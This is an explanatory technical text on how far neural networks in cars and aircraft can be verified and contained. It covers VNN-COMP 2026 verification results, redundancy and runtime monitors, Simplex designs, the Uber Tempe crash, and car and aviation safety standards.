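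Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the field's annual contest. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and refuting 47. These included the query about strong turns on which Reluplex had timed out. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled many of the queries in about two seconds each. In 2017, the property about distant intruders had taken an average of 2.7 hours per network, though on different hardware.

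In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. These totals don't measure how much of the general problem is solved, because the contestants propose the queries and vote on which to include.

| Network | Parameters | What had to be proved | Result for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
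| VGG16, which sorts photographs | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change slightly | 18 of 18 proved |
| A simplified object detector with pictures of 52 by 52 pixels | Not clear | The network still detects the object after small changes | 66 of 72 proved |
| Two small vision transformers | About 70,000 each | The label stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 proved |
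| Three traffic sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The label stays the same after small changes | None of 45 proved, 36 refuted |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner completed every proof for a network with 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of the proofs for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The organisers of the transformer test had removed the easiest cases, and transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The difficulty with transformers matters for driving because the vision-language models that some developers now use are very large transformers. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. But the test contains hardly any false properties that could reveal a faulty verifier, and the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers to other tests as incorrect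 or unsupported.

Memory also limits which networks can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes, before the verifier has stored any bounds. Dividing the weights between two processors reduced peak memory by about a third for wide networks.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. On a standard set of small pictures, one such network in the competition labelled 83.5 percent correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66 percent would keep the right label if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labelled only 57 percent correctly, and 35 percent were proven to keep the right label under those changes.

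### Nobody can write the formula for a pedestrian

A car maker would like to prove that its network reports a pedestrian in every image that contains one. To check this, a verifier would need a formula that identifies those images by their pixel values. But according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), anyone who could define correctness for such a task would probably not need a neural network.

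Researchers mostly prove a substitute called local robustness. They start with a picture x that the network labels correctly and prove that

for every picture x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each pixel value i, the network gives x′ the same label

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 pixel values. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down on the usual scale from 0 to 255, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible pictures, a number with more than 1,400 digits. A proof can cover all of them, which is impossible with testing. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which presents a tool for specifying and verifying machine learning programs, argues that the field still concentrates on robustness and needs languages that can express other properties.

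The set contains a huge number of images, but they differ very little. It includes the photograph with a little camera noise, but not the same truck from another angle or in fog. A robust network can also be wrong. If it labelled the side of a white trailer as sky, a verifier might well prove that it did so for every image in the set. On the road, every frame is a new starting picture, and nobody is there to supply the correct label.

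Some researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes. One of the competition's tests covers small movements of a robot's camera indoors. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 properties and refuted 6. But each proof covers a movement of only about a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, whereas a car at 74 mph moves more than a metre between frames. In another test, a generative network produces slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier checks whether a second network still reads them correctly. Six tools settled all 72 of these queries, proving 64 and refuting 8. This method covers larger and more natural changes, provided the generative network represents them accurately.

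AI has made proofs about ordinary code much easier to produce, as Anthropic reported in October 2026 in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. But easier proofs don't provide a specification for perception.

Besides defining a correct answer, engineers must specify which inputs the proof should cover. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, point out that experts often describe a system's operating conditions incompletely because it is hard to foresee how quantities such as speed and weather interact. They propose deriving the boundaries of these conditions from recorded data instead. That could reveal combinations the experts overlooked, but it would still miss any condition that nobody recorded.

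### From the network to the aircraft

ACAS Xu is meant to prevent collisions, but avoiding a collision is not one of the ten properties. Each property concerns one instruction at one moment. In flight, every instruction changes the aircraft's course and therefore the network's next input. Researchers call the network alone "open loop" and the network with its sensors and vehicle "closed loop".

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined the closed loop and found that the networks are unsafe. In part of one encounter it lists, the networks output a weak right turn for nine steps and then a strong one, while the distance between the aircraft falls from about 4,200 feet to 1,800. This doesn't contradict the Reluplex proofs, because the properties that Katz and colleagues proved don't cover the whole encounter.

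Engineers can deal with part of this problem by including the vehicle's motion in the proof. One competition test uses a simplified drone that moves in two dimensions and whose state is described by six numbers. The test's designers trained a controller together with a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the drone is from its target state. V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If a verifier proves that V falls at every step from anywhere in a region, and that the drone can't leave the region, the drone must settle at the target. The two leading tools proved 68 of the test's 80 queries and refuted the other 12.

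The controller and the Lyapunov function are small, and their quantities are exactly defined, so the specification problem doesn't arise. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) describes controllers of this kind as relatively easy to verify. But the proof applies to a model of the drone. In this test, the model is a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's equations of motion. It doesn't include a gust of wind or a worn propeller unless someone adds them.

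Cameras make closed-loop proofs much harder. One approach replaces the camera with a generative network. For a taxiing aircraft, this network takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and produces the picture the camera might record. The combined system then has only four inputs. Nine tools settled all 60 queries about it, proving in 59 cases that the steering command stayed close to a simple formula. The proofs cover only pictures that the generative network can produce, so if it cannot generate a baggage cart on the taxiway, they don't establish how the controller would respond to one.

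A separate annual competition covers closed-loop problems (Sasaki, 2026). Four tools took part in 2026, compared with 13 in VNN-COMP.

### Rounding and faulty verifiers

Most verification methods treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round their results. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Two computers that add up the same weighted inputs in a different order can therefore get slightly different results. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which sets out a standard language for writing properties, the usual file format for networks has no formal definition of what its operations compute. If engineers store the weights less precisely in the car than in the verified network, the proof does not cover the network in the car.

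Rounding matters most when an output lies very close to the limit. In the competition's 50-query cruise-control test, the organisers credited one tool with 34 proofs and two others with 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one query must have counted as both proved and refuted, probably because, under the rules, a counterexample counts even if it misses the limit by up to 0.0001.

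A safety margin solves much of this problem. If a verifier proves that the correct instruction always leads the others by at least 0.01, and engineers can show that rounding never shifts the difference by more than 0.0001, rounding will not change the instruction. Some tools also include rounding in the proof. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) takes this approach by verifying the network as the program that actually runs, though large networks remain difficult to verify.

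Verifiers can also have faults. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers marked incorrect or unsupported. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but a claimed proof is harder to check. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require a written proof that a separate program can check, so that users would need to trust only the checker.

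### Safety nets

When engineers have a complete table of right answers, they can use it as the specification. Christensen and colleagues did this for their aircraft safety nets, which pair each network with a small table of corrections. Their simplified horizontal system uses 40 networks, each with 53,792 stored combinations of inputs, and their vertical system uses nine networks with about four million each. Because the set is finite, testing every combination is as conclusive as a proof and needs no special verifier. The best designs had three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units. Their networks gave the right instruction for at least 97 percent of the combinations, and the corrections supplied the rest.

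However, the guarantee applies only to the stored combinations, and a real encounter almost always falls between them. If engineers rounded each measurement to the nearest stored value before passing it to the network, as an ordinary lookup table does, the guarantee would cover every input the network received. But rounding would remove the smooth change between stored values that may have helped an earlier ACAS Xu network outperform its table in simulation.

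An earlier safety net used formal verification to cover the inputs between the table's stored values. Its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove, for every point in each box, that the network would give only instructions consistent with the table. They used a fast bound-propagation method first, then exact solvers, including Reluplex, for the boxes it left undecided. Wherever the proof failed, the system used the table instead of the network. The guarantee applies only to one combination of aircraft speeds and to aircraft with no time left before they lose vertical separation.

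The newer system is also limited because its horizontal networks assume that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, while the full ACAS X specifications have up to 10,000 times as many combinations. Both kinds of safety net reproduce any mistake in the original table, so engineers must also show, by simulation or a closed-loop proof, that an aircraft following the table's instructions avoids collisions.

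## Can the rest of the system contain a network's errors?

The rest of the system can contain many, but not all, of a network's errors. A second sensor or a simple braking program can keep a car from hitting a solid object that the network missed, though this usually causes some unnecessary braking. Such backups work much less well when they share the network's weakness, or when recognising the error requires understanding the scene.

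An unreliable part can sit in a safe system if another part catches its errors in time and can respond safely. This principle is older than neural networks. The Therac-20's independent circuits kept a software fault from harming patients. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one that uses the control laws of the older 747.

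### Two detectors and the misses they share

Suppose a camera network and a second detector each miss 1 object in 1,000, and the car brakes if either one reports an obstacle. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same object one time in a million:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Suppose the second detector also misses 10 percent of the objects that the camera network misses. The joint miss rate is then 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse. Improving the second detector on other objects would not change this rate.

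Networks trained on similar data tend to miss the same objects because the data have the same gaps, such as a lack of examples of overturned trucks. The missed objects are often also hard to see for physical reasons, such as distance or fog. Engineers therefore prefer to do the same job with different methods, which *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) calls diverse redundancy. A lidar program that measures distances doesn't depend on what a camera network learned, though heavy snow can impair both.

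*The Safety Shell* (2023), a comparison of architectures for automated driving, gave simulated cars flaws such as wrong predictions of other vehicles' movements. In the test of one such flaw, a car with a single channel (one complete chain from sensing to planning) collided in 78 percent of runs, while a design with a second, unaffected channel had no collisions. When both channels shared the flaws, collisions in the two-channel designs increased.

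Voting among several networks has the same limitation. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a voter compares several AI perception models and excludes any that are inconsistent with the rest. If two of three models miss the same truck, the voter could exclude the one that detected it. The design also includes a separate perception path without AI, which protects against shared misses better than another network would.

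Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the sharing into a formula. They work at Mobileye, which sells such systems. With three sensing subsystems and a majority vote, the vote goes wrong only if at least two subsystems make the same mistake. There are three possible pairs, so

probability of a joint mistake ≤ 3cp²

Here p is the probability that one subsystem makes the mistake, and c measures how strongly the subsystems' mistakes are correlated. The value of c is 1 when the mistakes are independent and 100 for the two detectors that share 10 percent of their misses.

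To reach one dangerous mistake in a billion hours with c = 1, each subsystem may make one about every 55,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors conclude that testing on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, instead of a billion, would be enough. With c = 100, each subsystem would have to make mistakes one-tenth as often, and the test would have to be about ten times longer. Measuring c is the larger difficulty, because joint mistakes are too rare to count quickly, as they are with separately written programs.

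The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, also limits what developers can gain from redundancy. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), they may build redundant channels to a lower level of rigour only if each channel meets the original safety requirement by itself.

### When the detectors disagree

A car that brakes whenever either detector reports an obstacle will also brake for either detector's false alarms. Suppose each detector misses 1 in 1,000 real obstacles and raises a false alarm for 1 in 1,000 harmless objects, such as signs and bridges. Suppose also that all these errors are independent and that the car passes 100 harmless objects an hour.

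| The car brakes if | Real obstacles missed | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two detectors reports an obstacle | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 hours |
| Both of two detectors report it | 1 in 500 | 10,000 hours |
| At least two of three detectors report it | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,300 hours |

Requiring both detectors to agree makes the car miss twice as many obstacles as one detector would alone. The Tesla at Williston used this rule for automatic braking. Requiring two out of three detectors to agree is a good compromise, but it needs a third detector and loses much of its advantage if the detectors miss the same obstacles. At c = 100, the limit on missed obstacles rises to 3 in 10,000.

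BMW's Personal Pilot, a Level 3 system, uses a similar rule. Its normal driving channel combines data from all sensors. Separate channels, each using one sensor, compute their own safety limits, and the car switches to a safe fallback path if it violates two or more of these limits.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo XC90, while a human operator was supposed to watch the road. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 44 mph, that was more than enough time to stop.

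| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Expected it to stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Expected it to stay still or to move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Expected it to stay still, then to move along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
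| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began a gentle slowdown |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. A better-designed system could have coped with that, because her successive positions showed something moving steadily towards the car's lane. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. Without a record of her movement, it either treated her as stationary or predicted that she would follow the usual path of a vehicle or bicycle in that lane. The designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

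Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. In an emergency, the delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to act, but the system didn't alert her during that second. If braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the collision, the system would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

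Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began. Immediate braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed from the actual 39 mph to roughly 17 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

Uber had also removed a backup by switching off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

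The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as one contributing factor. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, removed the braking delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on. None of these changes required a perfect classifier. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

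### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a network's inputs or outputs during operation. One common type is designed to recognise inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution detection). It might measure how far the network's internal values for a new picture are from those for training pictures. Another method trains a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and reconstruct normal sensor data. The monitor treats an input as abnormal if the autoencoder reconstructs it poorly.

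Some of these detectors score very well. Ranjbar and colleagues cite one that correctly classified 90.2 percent of cases in driving data with artificially inserted anomalies, and another with an AUROC above 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen abnormal case a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But Ranjbar and colleagues warn that a powerful autoencoder may reconstruct even an anomaly well and so fail to flag it.

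Detecting that a network has missed something is much harder. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor for a network that finds road users in lidar data. The monitor computes five summary numbers, such as the average and the maximum, for each of the network's internal channels, and a small second network processes these numbers over four successive frames. The researchers counted a frame as an error if the lidar network missed at least one road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long ahead of the car. Of 6,019 test frames, 918 were errors.

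The monitor's AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that looked at one frame at a time. The lidar network's own confidence scored 0.436, which is worse than chance, probably because frames with errors tend to contain more objects and so more chances of a high score. To catch 95 percent of the errors, the monitor had to raise an alarm in 75.9 percent of the error-free frames. That would mean about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones. An alarm would raise the chance of a missed road user only from 15 percent to 18 percent, and a car that braked for every alarm would be braking most of the time. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight supervisory signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

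The results differ so much partly because a network can be wrong about familiar inputs and right about unfamiliar ones. It can miss an ordinary pedestrian half hidden by a parked car, for example, or correctly ignore a strange-looking billboard.

A novelty detector that reads a network's internal values can also miss novelties because of what the network learned in training. The National Academies call deep networks "lazy" because they learn only the features their task requires. If a network had learned to tell trucks from cars by height alone, it would represent a tall hay wagon as a truck, and the detector would not flag it. Engineers can test such a detector on novelties they have collected, but they can't check before deployment whether future novelties will resemble them. Christensen and colleagues left learned detectors out of their method for defining operating conditions from data,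 partly because such a detector would need its own operational design domain.

Predictions of another vehicle's path are easier to monitor than detections, because the car's sensors soon record where that vehicle went. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes a monitor that checks for a lasting rise in prediction error. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms, but it also delays the alarm when the rise is real.

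A weak monitor can still be useful if the response is mild. The National Academies give the example of a vision system that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may allow the system to recognise the object. An unnecessary slowdown delays the car by only a few seconds, so many more false alarms are acceptable than if each one caused an emergency stop.

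### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex design pairs a complex controller, which may contain neural networks, with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex controller normally controls the system. The designers define a set of safe states and, within it, a smaller recovery region from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. When the system reaches the edge of the recovery region, the simple controller takes over.

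Suppose the simple controller can only brake, at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second. At 20 metres per second (45 mph), the car travels 10 metres during the delay and 33 metres while braking. The simple controller must therefore take over before a stationary obstacle is closer than 43 metres. The complex controller can then be wrong in any way without causing a collision, provided the distance measurement is right and the brakes work. Engineers can also prove properties of a small controller like this one much more easily than those of a large network.

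The distance measurement is the weak point. Simplex was designed for systems in which control was the hard part, but in a driverless car the hard part is perception. If both controllers rely on the same perception network and it fails to detect a truck, the simple controller won't brake either.

### Does the monitor need perception as good as the network's?

A monitor apparently has to detect a truck itself to catch a network's failure to detect it. If the monitor can do that reliably, the network seems largely unnecessary, and if it can't, the monitor is of little use. Jackson and colleagues make this objection precise. They want a monitor to be verifiable (simple enough to prove correct), tolerant (it doesn't intervene without need) and sensitive (it prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions), and they argue that a conventional monitor can't be all three.

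Their example is a lidar monitor in falling snow. If it brakes when 10 percent of the lidar points show something close, snowflakes will stop the car on an empty road. If it waits for 90 percent, it will ignore a motorcycle. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from motorcycles could solve this, but it would probably be too complicated to verify.

One answer is to give the monitor an easier question. The network has to work out what an object is and what it will do next, whereas the monitor only has to establish whether something solid is in the way. Perception Simplex, an extension of the Simplex design, does this with a conventional lidar program whose limits engineers can calculate. The program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

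y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, it would detect anything at least 0.6 metres tall from 50 metres away. A car that brakes as in the earlier example could then drive at up to about 48 mph and still stop in time. The guarantee therefore comes with a speed limit.

The other answer, from Jackson and colleagues, relies on a result being easier to check than to find. In their design, the main system must send a monitor a "certificate" with each proposed action. To continue straight ahead, it selects lidar points that show a clear path, and the monitor checks that these points are genuine, far enough away and too close together for an obstacle to fit between them. The main system can use any method, including a neural network, to filter out points caused by snowflakes. If it has overlooked a truck, it won't find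 enough points beyond the truck for the certificate, and the monitor will block the action. The team tried the method on a race car and formally verified the lidar check.

Both answers meet the objection for solid objects already in the way, but neither helps much with questions that require interpreting the scene, such as whether a pedestrian at the kerb is about to step out or a police officer is waving the car through. The sensors must also work, because the monitor relies on the lidar's distance measurements.

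### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex brakes to a full stop for any obstacle the network has missed, even one beside the road. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tried to make it less cautious by letting the safety program use the network's estimate of where the lanes are. The program brakes hard for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything beyond that.

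They tested the design in a driving simulator, with ten runs per case, and made the driving network behave as if a stationary obstacle weren't there.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: runs that finished the route |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

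No system hit the obstacle in the next lane. In a separate experiment with a different simulator, the safety program sent the planner the missed obstacle's location so it could plan a new path. In 29 of 39 runs, the car finished its route instead of stopping.

Bansal and colleagues prove that using the lane information preserves the original guarantee if only obstacle detection fails. If lane and obstacle detection fail together, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex, though no riskier than the network alone. They treat the two as independent because neither uses the other's output. But in their tests one driving network did both using the same sensors, so glare or an unfamiliar road could well affect both at once.

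The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away. The researchers describe crossing traffic as an open problem, so the proof would not have covered the truck at Williston. Still, a program that brakes for large objects already in the lane might have reduced the impact speed there.

### Driving rules that limit the planner

A car can also detect everything around it correctly and still choose a dangerous path. Formal driving rules are meant to prevent this. The best known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care. RSS aims to ensure that the automated car never causes an accident and allows for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. If every road user followed the rules, there would be no accidents. But an automated car can't avoid every accident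 by following the rules itself, because it can't escape if it is surrounded by other cars and one swerves into it.

A rule about following distance shows the idea. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph). The one in front may brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, and the one behind reacts after half a second and then brakes at 6. The gap must be at least the distance the rear car needs to stop minus the distance the front car needs:

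25 × 0.5 + 25²/(2 × 6) − 25²/(2 × 8) ≈ 25.5 metres

A short program can check this many times a second, whatever method the planner used. But the result depends on the assumed braking and reaction figures, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want developers to agree on with regulators. If the rules are based on worst-case behavior by everyone on the road, the car will be too cautious to merge.

*SafetyNet* (2021) describes a neural network that plans a car's path and a rule-based layer that replaces the path if, for example, it leaves the road or crosses another vehicle's predicted path. In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95 percent and close calls by 40 percent, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5 percent. In the tests for *The Safety Shell*, an override based on RSS had to brake at 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit of what a car can do. It also failed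 to keep the car moving whenever an object remained in front of it.

Such rules apply to the road as the car perceives it. In Tempe, the system perceived a stationary object beside the car's path or a vehicle staying in the next lane, so a following-distance rule would not have triggered until the last second or two.

### Limits on place and speed

Developers can also keep a network away from situations it handles badly. Uber's system would start only on routes that the company had already mapped in detail. The one in Tempe was an 11.2-mile loop, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. The restriction worked as designed but didn't prevent the crash, because people also cross mid-block on familiar routes. Uber's operators had seen pedestrians do this there, and their training covered it.

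Software can easily enforce a boundary on a map. To enforce limits on conditions such as fog, developers need a detector, which they can train on examples from just outside the permitted conditions. According to the National Academies, it is then difficult to choose a threshold that catches essentially every departure from those limits without too many false alarms.

Speed limits are simpler and help with almost every kind of error. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph, but only 9 metres from 25 mph. At the lower speed, the network can recognise an obstacle much later and the car will still stop in time. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

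### Stopping safely

Most of these mechanisms end by stopping the car. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state the car should reach. For example, a 2018 Arizona order requires cars without a human driver to reach "a reasonably safe state", such as a complete stop, if the driving system fails.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. Stationary cars on freeways get hit from behind, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. Suppose a monitor stops a car needlessly once every 100 hours, and one in 10,000 of those stops leads to a serious rear-end crash. The monitor then causes one serious crash per million hours, so it makes the car safer only if it prevents more than one in the same time.

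Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but it is harder to do. The car has to find a free shoulder, check for cyclists and cross a lane of traffic, perhaps just after its perception has failed. Braking in a straight line needs only working brakes and steering. A car that has to pull over after losing its main system therefore needs a second set of sensors and a second computer that can at least carry out that maneuver.

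## What evidence do standards and regulators ask for?

Standards and regulators mostly ask for records of how a developer specified, trained and tested a network, and for an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. They seldom set a numerical target for the network to meet. Much of this framework is unfinished. Aviation's first standard for machine learning is still a draft, and the European Union has postponed its main duties for high-risk AI to 2027 and 2028. In the United States, carmakers can sell driving software without a regulator's prior approval.

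A standard is a technical document that committees of engineers write, and it binds a company only if a law or contract refers to it.

### Four car standards and one crossing truck

ISO 26262, the main car electronics standard, deals with harm from malfunctions. Engineers list the ways a function could malfunction and score each resulting hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and how hard it is for the driver to control (1 to 3). A total of 7 gives grade A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest.

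Suppose a car fails to brake for a truck crossing a highway. The crash could kill, so severity is 3, and crossing traffic is common on such roads, so exposure is 4. If at least 99 percent of drivers would brake in time, the control score is 1 and the hazard gets grade B. If fewer than 90 percent would, the score is 3 and the grade is D. The grade therefore depends on the share of drivers assumed to brake in time, and the record of Autopilot makes a high share hard to defend.

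The analysis of the Williston crash might not have reached that stage, because Tesla had not specified that its automatic braking should respond to crossing traffic. Under the standard's definition, failing to brake for the trailer was therefore not a malfunction.

Pavlitska and colleagues applied the ISO 26262 method to the known weaknesses of neural networks. For a network that misses objects in unfamiliar conditions, they derived the safety goal of reliable detection in "diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios". This is the right goal, but developers can't test scenarios that nobody has seen, so stating it doesn't bring them much closer to meeting it.

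ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They redesign or restrict the system to deal with known hazards, and test widely to find unknown ones. The crossing truck was a known hazard, since an NHTSA-sponsored project had described it in 2011. Under ISO 21448, Tesla would have had to make the car brake for crossing traffic, keep Autopilot off such roads, or justify relying on the driver.

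This standard is the most likely to have caught the hazard, but it was first published in 2019, in preliminary form. It also leaves developers to propose how much remaining risk is acceptable. Tesla could have listed the truck as a hazard and still concluded that its warnings to the driver were enough. NHTSA accepted much the same reasoning in 2017.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, but conclude that the existing standards do not fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks. Under the specification, developers derive requirements for the data from requirements for the vehicle. This step would have shown that a collection of pictures of the backs of vehicles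 was incomplete, but only if Mobileye's system had been required to detect crossing trucks.

UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to the National Academies, the case has to cover design decisions, risk assessments, tests and mitigations, and support each claim with evidence and reasoning. UL 4600 lists many hazards and pitfalls that the argument must address, but sets no minimum level of driving performance. It would not have applied to Autopilot, which a driver must supervise. The maker of a driverless car would have to explain how the car handles crossing traffic without relying on a driver to brake.

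### Why aviation's software rules don't fit a trained network

*Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) explains that DO-178C is the main document aviation authorities in Europe, the United States and Canada use to judge software. Under DO-178C, engineers break requirements down until a programmer can write the code from them without further information. They then trace the requirements to the code and the code back to the requirements.

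Tracing code back to its requirements would expose a hand-written rule that snow means "bear", because no requirement calls for it. But a reviewer would not find the rule this way in the network that learned it from pictures, because every weight served the stated requirement of telling bears from dogs. Measuring structural coverage would not expose the rule either, because the same loops run whatever the network has learned.

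The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), wrote in a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities that it may be hard to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking down requirements. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* is about why existing aerospace standards can't be relied on for AI.

The neural networks that regulators are prepared to consider have frozen weights, so they give the same output for the same input, apart from small rounding differences between computers. The AI working group of EUROCAE, a European standards body, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is misleading for these networks. The difficulty is that nobody has specified the correct output for most inputs.

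### Learning assurance

EASA's answer is "learning assurance", a set of checks on the data and training that replaces the missing link between requirements and code. It grew out of a project with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the process as a W, because it adds a second descent and climb to the usual V:

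1. Engineers derive requirements for the learned component from those for the aircraft.
2. They collect, label and divide the data.
3. They choose the type of network, the training method and the measures of success.
4. They train candidate networks and select one.
5. They evaluate it on test data that they kept apart.
6. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They verify the converted network, and check independently that the data were suitable and correctly used.
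8. They verify that the whole system meets its requirements.

EASA set out detailed objectives for these steps in a concept paper in March 2024. The developer has to define an operational design domain for the network, which can be narrower than the aircraft's. An aircraft might be allowed to land in heavy rain while its camera network is only meant for light rain. The network's domain can also include quantities that the aircraft's doesn't, such as how much vibration blurs the camera's images.

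Developers must also show where each item of data came from, how it was labelled and processed, and that the collection is complete and representative of the domain. They therefore still trace requirements, but to images instead of lines of code. Tracing can show, for example, that the training set contained runways in fog, but not that the network learned to recognise them.

The test data must not share any data point with the training data. A literal reading of this rule would let developers put one video frame in the training set and the next, almost identical frame in the test set. Keeping all data from a flight in the same set is much safer.

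EASA also warns that developers who change a network after a poor test result may need a new test set. Suppose a team tests 20 networks on the same 1,000 pictures, and each has a true error rate of 1 percent. The average network will get 10 pictures wrong, but the luckiest will typically get only about 5 wrong. If the team reports the luckiest network's score, it will claim about half the true error rate.

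### Will the network do as well in service?

EASA asks developers for a "generalisation bound", a limit on how much worse the network may do in operation than in development. One classical bound, which EASA gives as an example, is

gap < √((d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

Here N is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the type of network is. It is the size of the largest set of examples that, however they are labeled, some network of that type can fit.

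For a modest network with d = 1 million and 10 million training examples, the bound is about 0.55. If the network got 1 percent of its training examples wrong, the bound would guarantee only that its error rate in service is below 56 percent. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 124 billion examples. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose to be useful for large networks.

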